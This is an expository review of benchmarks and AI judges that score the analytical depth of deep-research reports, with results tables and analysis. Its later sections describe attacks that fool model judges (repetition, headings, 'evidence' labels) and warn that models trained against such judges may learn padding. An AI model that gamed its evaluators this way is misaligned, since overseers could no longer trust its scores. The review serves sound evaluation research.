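Two of the six categories come closest to measuring analytical depth. *Synthesis* items require a report to connect information instead of listing it, for example by identifying a trend across several studies. *Implicit* items cover points the prompt doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect.

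Gemini's system scored highest in the original test, at 67.7%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 66.4%. When partly satisfied items counted as failures, the two scores fell to 61.5% and 59.7%. Scores were also lower on tasks that required longer chains of reasoning.

Sharma and colleagues found that implicit and synthesis items together made up 45% to 50% of failures, and concluded that reasoning was a major weakness. That share is hard to interpret because it depends on how many items of each kind the rubrics contain. If half of all items were implicit, they would account for half of the failures even if every category were equally difficult. Scores within each category are more informative, and a later test provides them.

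### Results from September 2026

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compares the company's LongCat system with three commercial ones. The report also uses DeepResearch Bench II, which has 132 tasks and 9,430 items drawn from expert-written articles. The table gives the scores that come closest to measuring analytical depth. Its last row comes from Meituan's private benchmark.

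| Score (out of 100) | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, insight | 50.7 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, analysis | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
| ResearchRubrics, implicit items | 60.3 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
| ResearchRubrics, synthesis items | 60.4 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 78.9 |
| Private benchmark, analysis | 18.6 | 66.6 | 44.1 | 70.7 |

An insight score of 55.8 means that ChatGPT's reports earned roughly 26% more points than the 2025 references. The difference between these scores and the 2025 scores is not a measure of progress, because Meituan used GPT-5.5 as the judge for DeepResearch Bench, while Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses a third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the same benchmark.

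LongCat leads in every row, but its developer ran the comparison and had trained its models on research tasks with similar rubrics. The gaps between the other systems depend heavily on the rubric. Gemini and Claude are level on analysis in DeepResearch Bench II, but Claude is about 10 points ahead on synthesis in ResearchRubrics and 25 points ahead on the private benchmark.

On ResearchRubrics, ChatGPT scored lower for synthesis (69.1) than for meeting the prompt's explicit requirements (83.6). But synthesis was not its weakest category, since it scored about 64 for both citation quality and communication.

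### DEER: a fixed rubric with a claim check

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 items to every report, so that users can see where a system is weak across all subjects. It draws on 80 existing standards for research and professional reports. Its 50 tasks cover 13 fields and come from difficult exam questions that specialists rewrote as requests for reports.

A fixed rubric can't list what a particular report should contain, so a specialist wrote guidance for each task naming the essential content. The judge reads this guidance along with the rubric items and scores each item from 1 to 10. Of the 101 items, 66 concern *coverage* (whether the report includes the required parts) and 35 concern *quality* (how well it handles them).

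Insight falls mainly under *analytical soundness*, which combines a score for calculations with one for reasoning. The reasoning score depends on whether a report states its assumptions and steps, answers counterarguments, and avoids unsupported inferences.

GPT-5.2 with web search had the highest overall score, 6.62, followed by OpenAI's deep research system at 6.50. But models scored higher on analytical soundness when they didn't search. Each cell in the table below gives the score for analytical soundness first, then the score for *information integrity*, which measures the accuracy and quality of the evidence.

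| Model | No search | Web search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.3 / 1.1 | 4.4 / 5.1 | 4.8 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 / 2.3 | not tested | 5.6 / 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 / 2.3 | 5.1 / 6.9 | 5.3 / 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 / 2.1 | 6.1 / 5.6 | not tested |

Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can blur a report's argument. The choice of tasks may also contribute. One task asks when a standard algorithm for planning decisions converges on the best solution, and a model can largely explain this from its training. On a question like the bus purchase, a model without search would not know the buses' winter range, so it could hardly reason well about the purchase.

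DEER also checks claims that have no citation of their own. In the reports the team examined, 37.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence relied instead on a citation given elsewhere. The checker traces these claims back to that source.

This process handles inferences badly. Under DEER's rules, statements that a report derives for itself need no outside evidence, so the checker skips them and only the rubric can assess them. But these statements are hard to distinguish from claims that do need evidence. In one example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, then infers that higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. DEER's classification links this inference to the earlier source, which reports only a laboratory efficiency. Since the source has to state the core of a claim directly, a strict verifier would probably reject this reasonable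 inference.

### Deep FinResearch Bench: causes, counterarguments and consequences

Haque and colleagues' benchmark of investor reports has the most specific definition of analytical depth. A report must explain causes, deal with uncertainty, answer counterarguments, and include advice for investors under different conditions. The bus passage explains a cause and draws a practical conclusion, but it has no counterargument and only one scenario.

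The benchmark covers 25 companies and 100 reports by professional analysts at two firms. The AI systems wrote about the same companies on about the same dates, following instructions based on the structure of the professional reports.

Investor reports also make predictions, so their conclusions can be compared with what happened. The table lists the depth scores alongside the average error in forecasts of financial figures such as revenue and profit, and how often share prices moved in the direction a "buy" or "sell" recommendation implied. The analysts in the table are from the firm used for the main comparison.

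| Writer | Depth (1 to 4) | Forecast error (%) | Right direction after 3 months (%) | Right direction after 6 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 3.73 | 17.1 | 64.5 | 53.3 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 23.1 | 72.7 | 61.9 |
| OpenAI | 2.60 | 21.5 | 63.3 | 76.9 |
| Grok | 2.60 | 17.5 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Perplexity | 2.40 | 27.6 | 68.3 | 71.8 |

The analysts had the greatest depth and the most accurate forecasts, though Grok's forecasts were almost as accurate. Among the AI systems, Gemini had the greatest depth but ranked only third in forecast accuracy. After six months, the analysts' recommendations had done worse than those of every AI system.

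This is weak evidence against the depth score. Share prices over six months depend heavily on luck, and a writer who recommends buying nearly everything looks good in a rising market. A report can also reason well from what was known and still turn out wrong. But the comparison does show that a report with a high depth score can reach conclusions that prove incorrect.

### How many items test reasoning?

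An overall rubric score depends less on reasoning than one might expect. DeepResearch Bench II sorts its rubric items into information recall, analysis and presentation. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* doesn't give the number of items in each category, but we can estimate the proportions roughly from its scores. The overall score is the average share of items that a report passes, so it should be close to an average of the three category scores, weighted by each category's share of the items.

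LongCat scored 46.4 for recall, 60.7 for analysis, 83.1 for presentation and 51.4 overall. The overall score is so close to the recall score that most items must test recall. Shares of about 78% recall, 13% analysis and 8% presentation best fit all four systems and reproduce each overall score to within 0.2 points. Four systems are few for such an estimate, but analysis can't make up much more than a third of the items, because a larger share would put LongCat's overall score above 51.4 even with no presentation items.

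If analysis makes up 13% of the overall score, a 10-point gain in analysis raises the overall score by only 1.3 points. At that weight, LongCat's 9.5-point lead over Claude on analysis accounts for less than half of its 3.2-point overall lead.

In DEER, the overall score is the average of seven dimensions, and reasoning is half of one of them, so it determines about 7% of the total. Other dimensions, such as whether a report is helpful or considers several perspectives, also depend partly on good thinking. Still, a system could raise its reasoning score from 5 to 8 and gain only about 0.2 points overall.

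These proportions may suit a benchmark for whole reports, since readers also need facts and clear writing. But the separate analysis score is a better guide to analytical depth than the overall score.

### Does the rubric reward sound reasoning?

Even when analysis gets a separate score, a rubric may reward a report for mentioning a consideration whether or not the reasoning is sound, as with item 2 in the bus example. One item in *Dr. Bench* (2025) gives a report 2 points for showing "logical reasoning such as cause-effect or comparison". A clear introduction, body and conclusion also earn 2 points. The claim that Paramount uses its cash less efficiently than a much larger competitor would satisfy the reasoning item because it makes a comparison, even though its conclusion doesn't follow.

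Scoring quality separately only partly helps, because DEER averages the coverage and quality scores for each criterion that has both. A report that gets 9 out of 10 for coverage but 3 out of 10 for quality, because it reasons badly, still gets 6 on that criterion.

Training on broad judgments of insight raises a similar doubt. Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, trained a model to prefer answers that a judge had rated highly for clarity, insight and factuality. Its insight score rose from 6.52 to 7.50. Its factuality score, which measures agreement with key points from web pages, rose only from 43.4 to 44.3, possibly because the factuality ratings used in training were noisier and covered only some of the questions. The same judge supplied the ratings for both training and testing, so we can't tell whether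 the analysis improved or the model just learned to produce what that judge rates highly.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that better-written items would fix the problem. Item 2 could require the correct reason for the smaller savings, which is that the long routes, where the buses would save the most fuel, will keep their diesel buses. The flawed passage would then fail the item, and its score would drop from 75% to 5/12, or 42%. Alternatively, the rubric could keep the original item and add one that deducts 4 points for treating the buses' price as a reason for smaller fuel savings. That also gives 42%, but it works only if someone anticipates the mistake.

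Another objection applies to more precise items, which is that many of those meant to test reasoning really test for facts. ResearchRubrics, for example, gives as an implicit requirement that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. A writer needs some judgment to realise that these matter, but can satisfy the item by copying a sentence from a leaflet. In DeepResearch Bench II, one of LongCat's reports on portfolio management missed requirements that included Treynor, a name associated with a measure of investment performance, and CPPI, an investment strategy. Adding them might improve the report's coverage, but would not necessarily deepen its analysis.

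A good reply to this objection is that a rubric item can require a conclusion together with the facts that justify it, so a list of those facts alone would not satisfy it. Evaluators can also report scores for factual and logical items separately, as *Dr.Credit* does on one of its test sets. Separate reporting would stop a large number of recalled facts from hiding weak analysis, though it wouldn't make every logical item a good test of reasoning.

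There is still a trade-off between rejecting bad arguments and recognising unexpected good ones. Like a nugget that combines a conclusion with one reason for it, the revised item 2 would also exclude other good reasons, such as the electricity needed to heat the buses in winter. A general item could allow both good reasons, but only a judge who understands the argument could then reject the bad one. A rubric for the bus report could therefore use specific items for the conclusions that experts consider essential, and a graded item for how sound the report's other arguments are. A judge could score the specific items by recognising stated conclusions, but would have to work out whether winter heating would really reduce the savings to score the graded item.

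## Do judges of depth agree with experts, and can they be fooled?

A rubric score for reasoning is only as reliable as the judge that gives it. To test a model judge, researchers can show it and an expert the same pairs of reports and count how often both prefer the same report. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

The highest possible score on this test is usually well below 100%, because experts also disagree with each other. If three of five transport experts prefer the first of two bus reports, a judge can agree with at most three of the five, or 60%. A judge's agreement with experts therefore has to be compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

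### A blind comparison

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI judge agrees with experts and whether it can be fooled. The paper's method proposes research ideas that make sense but that few researchers would think of. An AI pipeline turned these ideas into experiments and reports, which GPT-5.5 compared. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the team recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person chose between two reports, using the same criteria as GPT-5.5 and not knowing which method had produced them. Five people judged each of 10 pairs.

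The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs.

The experts' disagreements leave a judge little room to improve on 68%. Five experts compared each pair, and they agreed with each other 58% of the time. Even a judge that always sided with the majority would match 72% to 78% of their individual choices, depending on how many votes split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

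But the test used only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no closer to the consensus than a typical expert. The experts also chose between whole reports and didn't score depth separately. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops research tools, which is another reason to want a larger, independent test.

### Endorsing a score that is already visible

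Agreement was much higher in a different kind of check, where people reviewed the judge's scores. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, took ten reports that a model judge had scored on DeepResearch Bench, half from OpenAI's system and half from their own. Five people with research experience read each report and its reference report. They then saw the judge's score and reasoning on each of 254 criteria, and marked 97.5% of these judgments "reasonable" rather than "unreasonable".

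This is a weaker test because people can find many different scores reasonable. On DeepResearch Bench, for example, a report scores 53 if it gets 8 points and its reference gets 7, and 47 if the points are swapped. The same person might accept either score, although one puts the report ahead of the reference and the other puts it behind. Reading a fluent argument for a score also makes it harder to form an independent opinion. Mixing in some deliberately wrong scores would have shown how readily the annotators accepted any score they were given.

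Shi and colleagues also report that the annotators agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.95 on a measure called Gwet's AC1. This mostly reflects how rarely anyone objected to the judge's verdicts. The five annotators made 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one person objected. They hardly agreed at all on which verdicts were wrong. *Fleiss' kappa*, another measure of agreement, would be below 0.1 for these marks, where 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly.

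### One set of reports, three judges

For Deep FinResearch Bench, Haque and colleagues had eight financial experts grade AI-written investor reports, using the same guidance as the model judges. The table shows how often each judge's grading of a pair of reports matched the experts', and how strongly their scores correlated. The grades cover analytical depth and three other qualities, including coherence.

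| Judge | Agreement on pairs (%) | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 0.16 |

Agreement with the experts depended heavily on the judge, even though all three judges used the same rubric. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts on none of the pairs of Perplexity reports. The paper gives no correlation for this combination, probably because Claude gave all of those reports the same grade, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate.

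GPT-5's 80% agreement with experts is encouraging, but the published percentages are consistent with only about 80 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of roughly ±9 points. Haque and colleagues also don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 80% is close to the highest agreement a judge could reach.

### When the judge missed bad reasoning

A judge can also give high marks to reasoning that experts reject. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a ruling on a case. The official examiners and GPT-4o both graded the three rulings, and GPT-4o was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell gives the examiners' score first, then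 GPT-4o's.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three rulings and GPT-4o passed them comfortably. For the two larger models, GPT-4o and the examiners gave nearly the same scores for language. They differed most on the law and the facts, the parts that require expertise. The rulings cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist, yet GPT-4o gave each ruling 28 out of 30 for legal provisions.

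Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct these scores. GPT-4o overrated GPT-4.1's ruling by 51 points and Bielik's by 77, so the examiners' 29-point difference between them shrank to 3. GPT-4o also put Claude's ruling ahead of GPT-4.1's, which the examiners had ranked first.

This evidence comes from one case and three texts, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The examiners presumably knew they were grading AI-written rulings, which may have made them stricter, but an invented article of law is an error regardless of who wrote it. The rulings looked legally valid to the examiners at first, and they found the faults only on closer reading, so quick human ratings might have agreed with GPT-4o.

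### ReportLogic: judging whether conclusions follow

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) is a test specifically for the logic of deep research reports. It defines good logic as *auditability*, meaning that a reader can trace the line of argument, understand each step and verify how the report reaches its conclusions. It divides auditability into three layers and eight dimensions. The last column gives the agreement (Fleiss' kappa) among the people who compared reports on each dimension.

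| Layer | Dimension | What a good report does | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-logic | Task alignment and claim clarity | Answers the question with a clear position | 0.71 |
| Macro-logic | Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the argument | 0.72 |
| Macro-logic | Internal consistency | Avoids contradictory figures and definitions | 0.42 |
| Expositional logic | Concept introduction and transition | Explains new ideas before using them | 0.76 |
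| Expositional logic | Local coherence | Connects each passage to the next | 0.68 |
| Structural logic | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Supports its main claims with specific evidence | 0.78 |
| Structural logic | Warrants and causal reasoning | Explains why the evidence leads to the conclusion | 0.73 |
| Structural logic | Qualifiers and counterpoints | States limits, exceptions and alternatives | 0.74 |

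The structural layer comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday arguments. In the bus report, the *claim* is that the city should start with the shorter routes. The *grounds* are that the buses run 150 kilometres on one charge in January and the long routes are 200 kilometres. The *warrant* is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, such as that a bus can't keep to its timetable if it has to stop and recharge. A *qualifier* might limit the claim to winter, and a *rebuttal* might be that the city could install chargers along the road. The flawed argument, which infers smaller fuel savings from the buses' price, has no sound warrant.

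One of the faulty reports in the study shows why a verifier needs to check consistency across the whole text. The report divides Chinese households into nine classes by wealth. Classes two to four make up 1%, 10% and 45% of households, and classes six to nine together make up about 25%. The fifth class has about 80 million households, or another 25% by the report's own figures. These shares add up to 106%, even without the first class. A verifier that checked each share separately could find every one plausible.

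*ReportLogic* does not test whether the facts are true. A report with an invented winter range could still get full marks for drawing the right conclusion from it, so this test can complement a measure of factual precision but can't replace it.

### How people compared the reports

Zhao and colleagues took questions from research benchmarks and two question-and-answer sites, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Four language models wrote reports on these questions. People with at least a master's degree in a field such as philosophy or linguistics then compared 1,572 pairs of reports. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

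For each pair, Claude 4.5 Sonnet read both reports and turned the eight dimensions into specific questions, with good and bad examples and hints about where to look. In a test on 200 pairs, two people agreed on which report was better 70% of the time with no rubric, 79% with general definitions and 82% with these specific questions. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and then 0.71.

Most of the improvement came from the general definitions. The specific questions added a little more, but some of that gain may have come from the questions, which a model wrote, steering the annotators. All three annotators will tend to agree if the questions direct them to the same passage, even if there is a worse fault elsewhere. This is still a stronger test than asking annotators to endorse a score they can see, because nobody told them which report to prefer.

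### LogicJudge and its competitors

The team also trained its own judge, LogicJudge, from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Three stronger models, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first labelled a large set of report pairs. The team kept a pair only if all three chose the same report, whichever report came first. LogicJudge learned to imitate these judgments from about 30,000 pairs. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for choosing the right report, −0.5 for the wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

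The table shows how often some of the judges chose the same report as the human majority. Each judge saw the two reports in both orders and had to match the majority both times, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | Research benchmarks (%) | Zhihu (%) | Quora (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
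| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 65.7 | 41.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9 | 68.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking mode | 59.8 | 69.6 | 65.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.1 | 56.7 | 51.7 |

LogicJudge came first on all three sets, but its lead was small. On the research benchmarks, which supplied only 102 pairs, it beat Qwen3-Max by one pair. Over all 1,572 pairs, it led Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than 2 points. The more useful result is that a fairly small open model can match much larger ones at this task and does about equally well on all three sets.

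Longer reasoning before the verdict made no consistent difference to agreement. Four models ran with and without a thinking mode on the three sets. Agreement rose with thinking in five of the 12 comparisons and fell in seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell by 32 points on Zhihu, but no other change was larger than 5 points, so this drop may come from a technical problem, such as answers in an unexpected format.

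### Attacks on the judges

To find out what the judges respond to, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter 300 reports in two ways. Two people checked that each altered version contained only the intended change.

The first kind of attack damages the logic in one dimension. For example, one report said that a technology for recording transactions could lead to a new financial infrastructure, though significant challenges remained. The attack rewrote this to call the new infrastructure "inevitable", with only minor adjustments needed. The attack succeeds if the judge prefers the damaged version on that dimension or calls it a tie.

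DeepSeek-V3 missed the damage most often, in nearly every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max were much harder to fool. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was weaker at noticing missing warrants and broken links between passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a model works out the missing step itself and doesn't notice that the report left it out. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the report would get credit for the judge's reasoning, which would be a serious fault in a judge of depth.

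When o3 did detect a fault, it was the best at assigning it to the right dimension. Qwen3-Max, by contrast, usually chose the undamaged report but also marked the damaged one down on dimensions other than the faulty one, so its overall preference is more informative than its separate scores for evidence, warrants and coherence.

The second kind of attack leaves the logic alone and changes only the presentation:

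- repeating the same points in more words
- adding headings, numbering and short summaries
- labelling existing statements as "evidence"
- rewriting existing links with words like "because" and "therefore"
- adding cautious phrases without naming any new limits

An attack succeeds only if the judge prefers the altered version, so a tie counts as resistance. Repetition misled judges most often. Extra headings and the "evidence" labels also worked fairly often, while cautious phrases had the least effect. LogicJudge, which was trained on thousands of judgments about logic, resisted most of the attacks, but it still favored longer text and often missed broken links between passages.

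The success rates of the two attacks aren't directly comparable because ties count differently in each. A judge that often declares a tie will look easy to fool in the first attack and hard to fool in the second.

### Ranking systems, scoring reports and training

A judge that is right about three quarters of the time can still rank systems correctly if its mistakes are random. Suppose system A writes the better report on 60% of questions, and the judge identifies the better report 75% of the time. On average, A then wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, of the comparisons. It will win a majority about 82% of the time with 100 questions and more than 97% of the time with 400.

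Adding more questions doesn't correct a judge's bias towards longer reports, just as it doesn't correct a verifier's bias. Suppose a judge identifies the better report 90% of the time when that report is the longer one, but only 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. If system A writes the better report on 60% of questions but its reports are always shorter, it wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, of the comparisons, so the worse system ranks first. Real systems differ enough in length for this to matter. Among the commercial systems that Fan and colleagues studied, the longest average report length was more than seven times the shortest.

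Current evidence supports using model judges to detect large differences between systems on general research questions. The judge should see each pair in both orders, the reports should be similar in length, and experts should have checked the judge without seeing its verdicts. Differences of two or three points are too small to trust. In a specialised field such as law, experts in the field should confirm even a large difference.

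A judge's mistakes can't average out over a single report. Its preference between two reports is wrong perhaps a quarter of the time, and more often when experts would find the choice difficult. A score for one report on its own is even less reliable, as the Polish rulings show. The judge's comments can still be useful if they point to a specific gap in the argument, because the reader can check for it.

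Using a judge to train a model is riskier than using it to rank reports, because the model can learn to fool the judge. If longer reports win comparisons without saying anything more, the model will probably learn to write longer reports, much as rewards for factual precision encouraged padding. None of these judges has been shown to resist being fooled in training. Before developers use one as a reward, it should at least reliably reject padded copies of a report and notice when a warrant has been removed.
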